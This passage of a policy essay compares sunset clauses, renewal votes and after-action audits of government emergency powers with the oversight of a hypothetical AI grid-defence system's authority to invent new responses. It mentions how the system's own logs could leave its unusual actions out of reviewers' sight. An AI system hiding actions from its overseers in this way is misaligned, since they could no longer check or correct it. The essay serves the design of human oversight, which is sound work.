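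So a legislature can refuse to renew a security power even when it hears serious warnings. A few days before the deadline, the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted the Joint Chiefs of Staff as warning that losing the power would "significantly impair U.S. security." This is evidence against the strongest reading of Berman's argument. However, Congress let the power lapse in large part because of distrust of the person about to take charge of it, not because it had reviewed the surveillance and found it unjustified. That can be a sensible reason to refuse, since a power that is safe with one official may be dangerous with another, but a different appointment might well have led to renewal with only moderate changes.

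The surveillance did not stop when Section 702 lapsed. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the law lets each approval run its full course even if the statute lapses. The court had given its latest approval on 17 March, about a month before the original deadline, so collection can continue until March 2027. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that wants reform, wrote that the April deadline was real for the statute but not for the programme. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter relaying a report by The Intercept. The lapse is therefore almost no evidence of how dangerous losing the power would be.

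In mid-November it was still unclear whether Congress would restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, thinks attaching it to a larger bill is the only way to renew it this year. Reform groups object that members would then have to accept or reject the whole defence bill, with no separate vote on warrants. Attaching renewal to a larger bill makes it much harder to refuse, even though the sunset clause itself doesn't change.

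### Who supplies the information

The court's approval of 17 March 2026 came with an opinion that the government has kept secret. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which relies partly on reporting by Wired and the New York Times, the court objected to filters that let analysts narrow the collected data to one American's messages without the approval, written justification and records that the law has required since 2024. Federal law required the government to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September, but it had published neither by 27 October. Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff, accused the administration of hoping to win renewal "while keeping Congress and the public in the dark."

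Eight days after the ruling, the government published a fact sheet crediting the FBI with 98.9% compliance in its searches for Americans. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that agencies did not log the filtered searches as searches, so these would appear in neither the audits nor the annual count. If that is right, the compliance rate covers only the searches the FBI logged as searches, and the number of searches may have fallen by less than the reported drop from 119,383 to 7,413. Outsiders cannot yet check this because the opinion is secret and the Justice Department is reportedly appealing.

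An AI shield could produce the same kind of gap without anyone hiding anything. Suppose the operator's log records only the responses that the shield classifies as new. If the shield changes the settings of a library response so much that the response does something different, it may still classify the result as a variation, and the log would omit it. At renewal, the board would then see a short list of new responses with a good safety record.

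Information from an interested party also has less value than it appears to. Imagine a regulator who thinks there is a 30% chance that the grid still needs synthesis authority, and who asks the vendor for a threat assessment. The vendor would report a need 95% of the time if the need were real and 90% of the time if it were not. When the report arrives and describes a need, the regulator should raise the 30% only to

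(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) ≈ 31%

The report may be long, detailed and accurate in every line and still be nearly useless for the decision, because the regulator would probably have received it anyway. An independent reviewer who reports a need 90% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it isn't would move the regulator from 30% to 66% with a positive report, or down to 5% with a negative one. (These numbers are invented too.)

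A reviewer who relied only on the shield's own data would be less independent, so the reviewer needs access to the sensors that the shield can't alter and should choose which incidents to examine.

### Making renewal harder

Molloy and colleagues conclude that sunsets protect democracy only if legislators draft them well and combine them with a substantive review. Among other things, they recommend appointing an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature before it decides on renewal. They also give a more encouraging example from ordinary regulation. Under a 2003 Australian law, most regulations expire after ten years unless the government exempts or defers them, and a later review found the system effective overall. But few people fear letting an old regulation lapse, so this success may not carry over to security powers.

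Bruce Ackerman, an American legal scholar, proposed in 2004 that each renewal of a state of emergency should need more votes than the one before. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve two months. The next two-month extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. In a long emergency, a minority of just over a fifth could therefore end the special powers, so the government would have to keep persuading its opponents. Ackerman expected this to push governments to deal with long-lasting threats through ordinary laws.

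Under this rule, a board of ten would need six votes to renew synthesis authority the first two times, seven the third time, and eight from then on. Suppose each member votes to renew with a probability of 80%, independently of the others and of earlier votes. The authority would then have about a 26% chance of surviving six renewal decisions, compared with about 82% if a simple majority were always enough. Real members influence one another and seldom change their minds. If each member's first vote settled all the later ones, the chances would still differ considerably, at 68% and 97%.

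The drawback is that three people out of ten could withdraw an authority the grid needs. Rising majorities make refusal more likely, whether or not it is right, so they make sense where wrongly renewing the authority is more dangerous than wrongly refusing to renew it. An operator with a safe fallback in the library could adopt rising majorities at little risk.

Governments can also avoid the rule by switching to another power. South Africa's constitution requires 60% of the National Assembly to extend a state of emergency after the first extension. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it month by month, and it kept the state of disaster in force for two years. An operator could do the same by letting one authorisation lapse and requesting a new one under a different name, which would reset the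 number of votes needed to six. The rule should therefore count every authorisation that lets the shield use unverified responses, whatever the operator calls it.

Judges can end an emergency power without waiting for an expiry date. In *Holmes on Emergencies*, Vermeule reconstructs Justice Holmes's view that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact, which judges should decide for themselves while taking officials' claims seriously as evidence. Government can do whatever the circumstances warrant during the emergency, but judges should declare it over as soon as it ends and rescind the special powers. Vermeule calls this "ex post sunsetting." This view explains Holmes's two opinions on rent control in Washington, since the wartime housing shortage that justified it in 1921 might have ended by 1924.

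This approach applies to permanent laws as well as temporary ones, and nobody has to predict how long the emergency will last. But it needs judges willing to contradict the government about a threat. Lauenroth describes American courts as extremely deferential on national security, and they often dismiss such cases without deciding them. Courts can also check a housing shortage much more easily than a secret threat.

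For the grid, a reviewer with technical knowledge and access to the data could do the judge's job. It would help to write down, when the operator first grants synthesis authority, which facts justify it and what would show that they no longer hold. After the battery attack, those facts might include the flaw that let attackers control home batteries and the lack of a library response to synchronised charging. If manufacturers repair the flaw and engineers verify a response, the reviewer could end the authority in July instead of waiting until March.

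### Expiry tied to evidence

Software could make part of that judgement continuously. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a November paper by an independent researcher, proposes that an AI agent's authority should depend on the evidence that currently justifies it. A person or organisation first sets a ceiling that the agent's authority can never exceed. Below that ceiling, an item of evidence e counts at time t only if

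Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ describes the state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence counts only if it has not expired and fits present conditions. The system works out which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports, and a policy uses those claims to determine what the agent may do now. If conditions move outside the range in which the agent was tested, its authority shrinks even though neither the agent nor the policy has changed.

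Each change in authority also raises a version number. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts version 42. The gateway to the market rejects the order because its approval is out of date. Shajari tested the design with a simulated trading system and does not claim that it prevents harm or that it works in other fields.

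On a power grid, the evidence might be a test of the shield's drafting module that is valid for a year and assumes home batteries supply at most 5% of peak demand. If their share reaches 8% in the fourth month, the test no longer applies, and synthesis authority ends eight months earlier than it would under a fixed one-year limit.

However, when a new attack made thousands of batteries charge in step, tests that assumed independent batteries no longer applied. A strict version of Shajari's rule would have withdrawn synthesis authority at that moment, much as Yazdinejad and colleagues' rule narrows a machine's powers when its confidence drops. Evidence for keeping the authority during a new attack would have to show how well the shield handles surprises in general. Engineers could leave several kinds of attack out of its grid model, test it against them in a laboratory, and measure how often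 its improvised responses do harm. Good results would support the authority in unfamiliar conditions, but only to the extent that real attacks resemble the ones tested.

Evidence-based authority can also return on its own, because in Shajari's design restored or new evidence can expand an agent's authority again, up to the ceiling. The shield could therefore regain synthesis authority every year without anyone deciding that it should. The operator can avoid this by using both limits, so that the authority ends on a fixed date or when the evidence fails, whichever comes first, and only people can renew it after that date.

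### Rules that bind later rules

An AI defence system's crisis-time authority to invent new responses may become permanent even if it is set to expire automatically. A tired board may renew it every year, or someone may remove the expiry date, as Congress did in 2006 for most of the Patriot Act provisions that were due to expire.

Hardware could stop anyone from removing a sunset clause's expiry date. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a proposed security processor that would sit alongside an AI chip and make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. The report examines how countries could use such chips to enforce rules on AI and update those rules over time, with features such as limited lifetimes for updates, a baseline set of rules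 to fall back on, and "rules about future rules."

A grid shield could use the same features. Its processor might reject any renewal that lasts longer than a year, has no expiry date, or is not signed by both the operator and the regulator. Without a valid renewal, the shield would fall back to its pre-verified library. This would prevent a chief executive from making synthesis authority permanent by editing a file after a frightening week.

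Aarne and Petrie also suggest that countries that distrust each other could each supply a security processor for a device, which would lock down if the processors disagreed. The operator and the regulator could check renewals in a similar way, provided that a disagreement disabled only synthesis authority and left the rest of the shield running.

This technology is still a proposal. It could lock in a rule that turns out to be wrong and that nobody can change later, and it could enforce a dangerous permission as firmly as a safe limit. It also can't improve the renewal decision itself, because a processor can check that the regulator signed the renewal but not whether the regulator reviewed anything before signing.

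### If the deadline falls during an attack

One objection to a sunset clause is that the authority might lapse during an attack. In the NPR report republished by Michigan Public, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, made a moderate version of this argument about Section 702. He thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could have reduced to zero, though he did not consider the lapse a "horrific risk."

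A gap in synthesis authority after it expires is a bigger risk than a lapse during an attack. The gap could last weeks if the board is still arguing about renewal, and an attacker who knows the expiry date can wait until the day after. A lapse during an attack should be rare. If an attack that needs synthesis authority comes once in five years and lasts six hours, the chance that a given expiry falls during one is about 1 in 7,300.

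Transition rules like those that kept Section 702 collection going can prevent an abrupt stop when a law lapses. Companies must still obey orders that were in force at the time of the lapse, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Yahoo tested a similar arrangement during a lapse in 2008 by refusing to comply with an order issued under the predecessor law, but the surveillance court ruled that the order was still valid, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*.

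The arrangement also makes it easier to refuse renewal. The Brennan Center complained that supporters of Section 702 were pressing members of Congress by claiming that surveillance would "go dark" on 12 June. Legislators who know that collection will not stop overnight can consider the power itself as well as the danger of a gap. But nine months of continued collection is far longer than a safe handover needs, and the government could gain most of a year by getting a new court approval shortly before the deadline.

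An operator could use a much shorter version. If synthesis authority expires during an attack, the shield could keep responding to that attack for up to six hours, but it could not open a new crisis. Responses already running would stay in place until engineers replaced them, because suddenly restoring protection relay settings could cause an outage. A rule written in advance would provide the extra time, so nobody would have to grant it in a hurry, and the security processor could enforce the limit.

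The board should also vote well before the deadline, perhaps in early February if the authority expires at the end of March. If it refuses to renew, the engineers have almost two months to improve the fallback responses and practise drafting their own. A board that votes on the last night, with nothing prepared, would find it very hard to refuse.

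## After-action audits

An after-action audit should establish how the shield has used its synthesis authority, because a board needs to know this before voting on whether to renew it. There are no public audits of such a shield, so the evidence comes mainly from reviews of governments' emergency powers.

### The questions and their records

An audit of response 201, which changed protection relay settings during the battery attack, would ask four questions:

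| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Was there a crisis? | Readings from sensors the shield can't alter, the trigger's settings that evening, and the name of whoever declared the crisis |
| Would a library response have been enough? | A snapshot of the grid just before the shield acted, the library responses it considered, and its reasons for rejecting each |
| Did the new response stay within its limits? | The limits in force, every command the shield sent, and the relay settings before and after |
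| What harm did it do, and to whom? | Outage times by neighbourhood, equipment inspections, and reports from hospitals, customers and neighbouring utilities |

Auditors check the limits mostly by comparing the commands with the rules, which works only if someone wrote the rules down. Nobody had limited the area or duration of response 201, so an auditor could truthfully report that the shield broke no rule, but the board would learn very little from that report.

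Much of the harm will be missing from the shield's log. A ventilator in someone's home may have stopped for a few seconds, or a transformer that ran with the wrong relay setting may fail two months later. Auditors therefore have to interview the people affected and inspect the equipment again after some time. They should also check whether the shield kept disconnecting the same few neighbourhoods to keep the power on for everyone else.

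The hardest thing to establish is whether a library response would have been enough, because the shield did something else and the sensors recorded only what happened after that. The closest library response, blocking the attacker's traffic, would have frozen the batteries in whatever state they were in. That might have worked, because a grid that can't cope with repeated swings in power can sometimes cope with a steady surplus or shortage.

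Engineers can estimate the answer by replaying the evening in a simulator, starting from the snapshot and using the library response instead. They first have to add synchronised batteries to the model and guess how the attacker would have reacted. To use invented figures, suppose that response 201 had an expected cost of $2 million, including the risk to unprotected transformers, and that a blackout would have cost $50 million. Response 201 was then the better choice if blocking the traffic carried more than a 4% chance of a blackout. One reasonable assumption about the grid's reserves might put that chance at 1%, and another might put it at 30%. The auditors should then report the range and the assumption behind it, because a yes or no would hide how uncertain they are.

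### Canada's compulsory inquiry

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (Department of Justice Canada) requires the government to open an inquiry within 60 days of the end of every national emergency, even if nobody complains or calls a vote. The inquiry's report must reach both Houses of Parliament within 360 days of the emergency's end.

Canada's government first used the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022, in response to protests over COVID-19 restrictions in which trucks blocked streets around Parliament and several border crossings. It banned some public assemblies and directed banks to freeze the assets of people involved. CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) gives the legal definition of a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety, exceeds what a province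 can handle, and cannot be dealt with effectively under any other law of Canada. For an AI defence system, that last condition is close to asking whether a library response would have been enough.

The inquiry, called the Public Order Emergency Commission and led by the judge Paul Rouleau, began on 25 April 2022 and met its deadline. It received about 85,000 documents, interviewed 139 people, heard testimony from 76 witnesses and wrote a report of 2,085 pages (Public Order Emergency Commission, 2023).

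Rouleau also had unusually good access to records. In his statement on the report, published by CTV News as *Read the full transcript of Emergencies Act inquiry commissioner Paul Rouleau's statement*, he said his lawyers had security clearance to read classified documents. For only the fourth time in Canadian history, the cabinet waived confidentiality over its records, in this case the information it had when it debated using the Act. But CKPGToday's *Rouleau report addresses six questions raised during Emergencies Act hearings* (2023) notes that the eight ministers who testified did not disclose advice they had received. The public saw much less than the commission. The federal government handed over about 31,000 documents, but the Privy Council Office (2024), which supports the cabinet, counted only 4,029 federal items in the commission's online exhibits.

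Rouleau concluded that the government had met the legal threshold, because the cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe there was a national emergency. He said he reached it reluctantly, did not find the factual basis "overwhelming", and thought reasonable and informed people could disagree. He judged the measures mostly appropriate and effective, but criticised the asset freezes. Banks had no discretion over whose accounts to freeze, and people who had stopped breaking the law had no clear way to get their money back.

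In January 2024 the Federal Court reached the opposite conclusion about the threshold. Justice Mosley found that the government's reasons for declaring an emergency did not satisfy the Act, and that some of the measures violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms (*Amended Reasons for Judgment*, 2024). He heard the case although the government had already revoked the emergency. He also held that the Act's own inquiry and parliamentary review did not replace review by a court, as Torys' *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government's powers* (2024) explains.

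The government appealed and lost. *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal's summary of its 16 January 2026 ruling, states that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that existing laws could not resolve the situation. The court also objected that the order on assets required banks to disclose people's property without a warrant.

On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups, according to its docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Written arguments are due as late as May 2027, more than five years after the emergency, and the court has not set a hearing date.

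### Why the inquiry and the courts disagreed

Mosley, who took his facts from the parties' court filings, wrote that the parties argued less about what had happened than about how the law should characterise it. He chose not to repeat the detailed history because the commission's report had already covered it thoroughly. The audit had therefore given the public a full account of the events, though it did not settle the legal question.

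Hindsight may explain part of the difference. Mosley said that if he had been at the government's tables at the time, he might have agreed that using the Act was necessary (Canadian Lawyer's *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*). In National Magazine's *Hindsight 2022*, the law professor Leah West notes that Mosley had a fuller record of the facts and law than the cabinet did. The government complained on appeal that he had used information it did not have when it decided, according to Law360's *Ottawa files its appeal of Federal Court's ruling*. But CityNews reports that the Court of Appeal took into account the record available at the time of the decision and still ruled against the government.

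People probably also disagree because they mean different things by "existing laws were enough". In discussing the appeal ruling, Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* notes that protests elsewhere in Canada ended under existing legal authority, which suggests that the authorities already had the powers they needed. Rouleau thought better preparation and policing could probably have avoided the emergency, but the cabinet had to decide after those failures. So existing powers might have been legally sufficient even though the police were not using them well enough to end the protest.

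An auditor would face the same ambiguity with an AI shield. A library response might have stopped the battery attack if the operator had used it ten minutes earlier, or if the backup link had not been down for repairs. In that case, Response 201 might have been justified when the shield deployed it, even though competent preparation would have made it unnecessary. The audit should assess the deployment and the preparation separately, because they lead to different remedies. If the shield wrongly rejected a response that would have worked that evening, the engineers need to fix its search. If the operator let the backup link fail, the operator needs to maintain it, and the attack is a weak reason to extend synthesis authority.

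Rouleau said his report did not bind the courts. If his finding had been final, future governments could have treated protests on the scale of 2022 as a settled example of a national emergency. The court rulings have prevented that, at least for now. Similarly, when an auditor approves a crisis declaration, the operator may treat that case as the minimum for the next one, which could gradually loosen the trigger without any change to its wording. An audit should therefore record how close the decision was, as Rouleau did, and leave an outside body free to disagree.

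### The Australian monitor

Australia has a standing auditor, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, who reviews its counter-terrorism and security laws. In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) argue that these reviews had little effect on one of the country's most controversial powers.

A 2003 law let ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, obtain warrants to question people compulsorily and to detain them for up to seven days. The law had a three-year sunset clause. When it came up for renewal, a parliamentary committee recommended a new limit of five years, but Parliament set the limit at ten years.

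In 2012 the first monitor, Bret Walker, found the questioning power useful and thought it should stay. He opposed the detention power, which ASIO had never sought to use, because nobody had shown him a real or hypothetical case in which no other measure would be enough. In the terms used for shields, Walker asked whether a library response would have been enough and concluded that it always would.

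Parliament did not remove it. In 2014, before the scheduled review, it extended the whole regime to 2018 and ordered further reviews by the next monitor and then a parliamentary committee. Blackbourn and McGarrity feared that overlapping reviews would produce conflicting advice and let Parliament choose the recommendations it liked. Walker had also made nine recommendations on questioning, six of which would have restrained the power. Parliament adopted three of the nine, including only one of those six. That one removed an officer's authority to kill someone who was trying to avoid being taken into custody, in certain circumstances. Another of the three abolished the rule that questioning must be a last resort.

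These counts cover one power and one monitor's recommendations, and a legislature may have good reasons to reject advice. Parliament did later repeal the detention power, as Walker had advised, in the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Act 2020, eight years after his report. His review may have helped to end detention, but ASIO had never used that power, so it was easy to give up. The same Act extended compulsory questioning, which ASIO had used, beyond terrorism to espionage and foreign interference.

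### How audits fail

An audit can be useless because there are too many records to read. Norwegian hospital staff made more than 295,000 overrides in one month. Checking them, even at two minutes each, would have taken about 60 people working full time for a month.

One incident can also produce a great deal of material. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the July 2026 incident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation on 26 August, a little over six weeks after the incident, and described the investigation as brief.

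Random sampling makes large logs manageable. If a fraction f of all uses is improper, the chance that a random sample of n uses contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of uses are improper, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including one, whether the log holds 10,000 entries or 295,000. But if only one use in 10,000 is improper, the same sample has a 1.5% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect repeated misuse, but it is likely to miss a rare disaster. Auditors should also read every case in which the shield acted on something especially dangerous, such as protection relays. The operator must not choose the sample and shouldn't know in advance which cases it will include.

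Judging a decision by its outcome is a more tempting mistake. The lights mostly stayed on after response 201, so people will be inclined to think the shield chose well, but one success is weak evidence. Suppose auditors think a shield is equally likely to be one whose new responses work 98% of the time or one whose new responses work 90% of the time. One success should raise their confidence that it is the more reliable shield from 50% to only about 52%. A failure would lower it to about 17%, but even the more reliable shield sometimes fails.

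One remedy is to hide the outcome from reviewers at first. They would get the log up to the moment the shield acted and decide, in writing, whether the response was reasonable given what was known then. After that, they would learn what happened and assess the harm. This would also answer the Canadian government's complaint about hindsight. Local engineers will know whether there was a blackout, so the reviewers should come from elsewhere. The operator could also mix real cases with simulated ones.

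Reviewers can also go wrong by looking only at cases that ended badly. Suppose a shield has used synthesis authority 40 times, and two of those uses caused blackouts. Auditors examine the two and find that the shield changed relay settings in both. If it also changed relay settings in all 38 successful cases, the changes don't distinguish the failures from the successes. If it did so in only three of the 38, the changes look much more suspicious.

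A review triggered only by failure also misses cases where the shield succeeded by luck, or where it invented a response when the library already had a good one. Canada avoids this by requiring an inquiry after every declared emergency, however it ended. Operators could likewise review every use of the authority while uses are rare, and switch to random samples if they become common. The sample should include crises in which the shield had the authority but didn't use it, because those are the best evidence of how well the library works in a crisis.

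Finally, an audit may have no effect, as happened with most of Walker's recommendations to restrain questioning. The simplest remedy is to make synthesis authority lapse if nobody files an audit by a set date. The security processor that could enforce expiry dates could also enforce this rule, by blocking any new grant of crisis authority until it receives an audit signed by an outside reviewer.

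Automatic lapse ensures that an audit is written, but a worried operator could meet the deadline with two pages of reassurance. The outside reviewer should therefore be able to reject an audit that leaves any of the four questions unanswered. A bad finding also needs an automatic consequence. For example, if the shield exceeded its limits, it could lose the authority at that site until engineers have fixed the cause, unless the regulator restores the authority sooner and publishes its reasons. The regulator would then have to make a public decision to ignore the audit, whereas Parliament could ignore Walker by doing nothing.

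The consequences of a critical audit shouldn't always be severe. If every criticism ended synthesis authority everywhere, reviewers who thought the grid needed that authority might soften their findings, and engineers might stop reporting small errors. Limiting the authority's area or duration will often be enough. Engineers may also want to use a favourable audit to support adding a response to the library, so it makes sense to decide beforehand what the audit must show to justify the addition.

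### A platform with a 30-day review

Nayak and colleagues built regular audits into the hypothetical defence platform they scored. The platform would undergo a public legal review before deployment, could not disrupt or destroy anything outside its own country's networks, and would have a switch to stop it in real time. It would log its actions for 30-day legislative review.

They scored human control over it with the formula

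0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Each letter is a score from 0 to 1. U measures how well the state understands the system, P how well it can predict the system's actions, O whether someone can override them, T how much time there is to intervene, and A whether anyone can audit them afterwards. Based on its inventors' scores, the platform received 0.91, above a pass mark of 0.875. But the pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian, and the platform falls short of the 0.98 required for wholly civilian targets, such as hospitals and power grids.

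The pass at the lower mark is also fragile. Three separate instances of a large language model, working independently from only the scoring rules and short summaries, gave the platform between 0.80 and 0.82. Their close agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three human experts would be, because instances of one model may well share the same mistakes. Nayak and colleagues call the platform's pass the weakest claim in their paper, and leave open whether any system that a state could deploy would clear the mark.

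The weights and pass mark are illustrative, and Nayak and colleagues designed them for weapons, whereas a grid shield mostly acts on equipment that its own operator controls. The formula is still sensible in not letting audits replace the ability to stop the system. Auditing adds at most 0.10 to the score, and a system that nobody can override scores at most 0.70, however thoroughly a legislature examines it later.

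Under the scoring rule for audits, a system gets full marks if it logs its actions, keeps the logs and lets a body outside the unit that deployed it review them. The weakness is that the rule doesn't require that body to read the logs or act on what it finds, so a legislature could leave the logs unopened for years without lowering the score.

Thirty days is probably enough to check the trigger, the limits and the most visible harm from a single crisis. The replay in a simulator may take longer, and delayed equipment failures can certainly take longer to appear. An operator could require a short report within 30 days and a full one within six months. If the battery attack came in January and the board voted on renewal in early February, the board might have only the short report. It could then renew the authority only until the full audit arrived, rather than for another year. It should be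 allowed to do that only once, because otherwise the unfinished audit would become the reason for every extension.

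## Emergency measures that entered the ordinary rules

Even if a shield's synthesis authority lapses on schedule, engineers still have to decide whether to add response 201 to the pre-verified library. Governments, regulators, central banks and software companies have faced a similar choice about measures they adopted through a faster process than usual. None of the four cases below involves an AI system that invents its own responses, so they are only analogies.

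### French counter-terrorism powers

France declared a state of emergency within hours of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 and ended it on 1 November 2017. During the emergency, prefects, who represent the national government locally, could order police to search a home without asking a judge. The prefects only had to believe that someone might threaten public order and security. They ordered about 4,500 searches, according to the *Étude d'impact* (Assemblée nationale, 2021), the government's impact study for a later bill.

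A new law took effect as the emergency ended. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi renforçant la sécurité intérieure* (2017), gave officials four powers that resembled the emergency ones but had tighter limits:

| Power | During the emergency | From November 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching homes | A prefect decided alone | A judge in Paris must agree first, and only to prevent terrorism |
| Restricting a person's movements | The minister could keep someone at home for up to 12 hours a day | The permitted area must cover at least the person's town, for 12 months at most |
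| Closing places of worship | Any threat to public order was enough | Only to prevent terrorism, for six months at most |
| Controlling access to an area | Justified partly by the emergency itself | Only for places or events at risk of terrorism, for a month at a time |

Officials could still search or restrict someone whom no prosecutor had charged with a crime. The biggest change was that prefects now needed a judge's approval to search a home. In the first three years, prefects made 406 requests and the judge refused 49, or about one in eight, mostly because the prefect had not shown a serious enough threat. The police carried out about 300 searches in that time, roughly eight a month, compared with about 190 a month under the emergency. The need for approval can't account for the whole drop, since the threat had also changed and prefects sought far fewer searches.

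Use of the new power could also grow quickly. After a terrorist murdered the teacher Samuel Paty in October 2020, the interior minister decided to have many more homes searched. Prefects made 176 requests that month, compared with four in the same month a year earlier. Police searched more than 200 homes within weeks, which led to legal proceedings against five people, one of them in connection with terrorism. The government didn't have to declare an emergency, because the power was already part of ordinary law.

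Parliament had set the four powers to expire at the end of 2020. Early that year the government drafted a bill to make them permanent, but then the pandemic came. Parliament extended the powers only to 31 July 2021 because a full debate was too difficult during the pandemic, according to a report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. The law committee of the Sénat, the upper house, had wanted to make the powers permanent straight away, and complained in *Le projet de loi relatif à la prévention d’actes de terrorisme* (2021) that the delay had served no purpose.

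France made the powers permanent one day before they were due to expire. Article 1 of the Journal officiel's *Loi no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (2021) repealed the expiry date in a single sentence. It also made permanent the government's duty to report to Parliament every year on how it uses the powers, which would otherwise have expired with them. Other articles narrowed some powers and widened others. Prefects could now renew a security zone only once, for up to a month. They could also close buildings attached to a closed place of worship, and the police could seize a computer if its owner refused to give access to its data.

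Parliament had more than three years of experience to judge by in 2021, but much of its evidence came from the ministry whose officials used the powers. With some of the ministry's reasoning, it's hard to see what evidence could have counted against a power. The impact study acknowledges that checks at security zones turned away few people and found few weapons, but takes this as a sign that the zones deterred attackers. A terrorist attacked the Strasbourg Christmas market inside a zone in December 2018, and the study concludes that no measure can remove all risk.

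At first, prefects used some zones for purposes other than preventing terrorism, or kept them in place permanently. The study attributes this partly to pressure to keep security as high as it had been during the emergency. In response, the ministry reminded prefects of the rules, and the 2021 law limited renewals.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, was a more independent check. In March 2018 it struck down the rules on seizing documents and objects during searches because the rules did not regulate what officials could do with the seized items afterwards. Parliament later restored the power to seize documents, with more safeguards. The government decided it could manage without the power to seize objects, since officers could photograph them and still seize illegal items under criminal law.

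The Council also kept the 12-month limit on restricting a person's movements. By October 2020, 51 of the 66 restrictions in force applied to people who had left prison, a group that would keep growing as people convicted after 2014 finished their sentences. The government wanted to extend the limit to two years for people with long terrorism sentences. The Council had already held that such a restriction cannot continue for as long as the threat does, however serious it is, and it struck the extension from the 2021 law.

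The changing use of these restrictions can support either reading. The government may have learned that released prisoners needed closer supervision than the courts provided, or officials may have found a new use for an emergency power, much as the War Finance Corporation went on to finance exports. The Senate committee thought the courts should supervise the released prisoners instead, which suggests the emergency model was not the only way to meet the need.

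### Two emergency authorisations for COVID-19

In the United States, a drug company normally has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that a new drug works. In a declared emergency, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation on a lower standard. The agency must reasonably believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

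On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some patients in hospital with COVID-19 who could not take part in a trial. The drug had shown activity against the virus in the laboratory, and there were some encouraging reports from patients, but no large randomised trial had tested it. (In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so that other differences between the groups should average out.)

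RECOVERY, a large British trial, then found no benefit. In its final results, 27% of patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those given only usual care. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it. It concluded that the drug was unlikely to be effective and that its possible benefits no longer outweighed its risks, which included serious heart problems.

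Hydroxychloroquine stayed on the market after the FDA revoked its emergency authorization, because it already had full approval for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but the emergency use did not become an approved use.

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had much better evidence from the start. Its makers had tested it in a randomised trial of about 44,000 people. Among those without earlier infection, eight who received the vaccine developed COVID-19, compared with 162 who received a placebo, an efficacy of about 95%. The main gap was long-term follow-up, because when the FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December 2020, half of the participants had been followed for less than about two months after their second dose.

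The FDA gave the vaccine full approval for people aged 16 and over on 23 August 2021. By then it had longer-term results from the trial, which put efficacy at 91% and included at least six months of follow-up for about 12,000 vaccinated participants. The agency also inspected factories and reviewed how the company made the vaccine. It required further studies of heart inflammation, a rare side effect that doctors had noticed after the authorisation.

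Widespread use of the vaccine revealed a side effect too rare for the original trial to detect reliably. But once the vaccine was available, leaving people on a placebo for years would have been hard to justify, so many of them received the vaccine. Researchers could then learn less from the trial about how the original vaccine and placebo groups compared in the long run.

Something similar could happen to response 201. If the shield used it in every later battery attack, engineers would learn about its rare side effects but would have no attacks handled without it for comparison.

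Not every emergency authorisation led to a second examination. The federal public health emergency for COVID-19 ended on 11 May 2023, but the FDA's authorisations rested on a separate declaration and remained in force. A company that never applied for full approval could therefore continue for some time under the lower standard. The vaccine and hydroxychloroquine did receive a second examination, but the system did not require one by a fixed date.

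### The Federal Reserve's swap lines

When the financial crisis began in 2007, many European banks had used short-term dollar loans to buy American assets. Lenders became reluctant to renew those loans, and the European Central Bank (ECB) could not create dollars to replace them. The US Federal Reserve supplied dollars to the ECB through a swap line, and the ECB lent them to the banks.

In a swap, the Federal Reserve gives the ECB dollars and receives euros of the same value. They agree to return the same amounts on a set date, even if the exchange rate changes. The ECB lends the dollars to banks, pays the Federal Reserve interest, and bears the loss if one of those banks fails.

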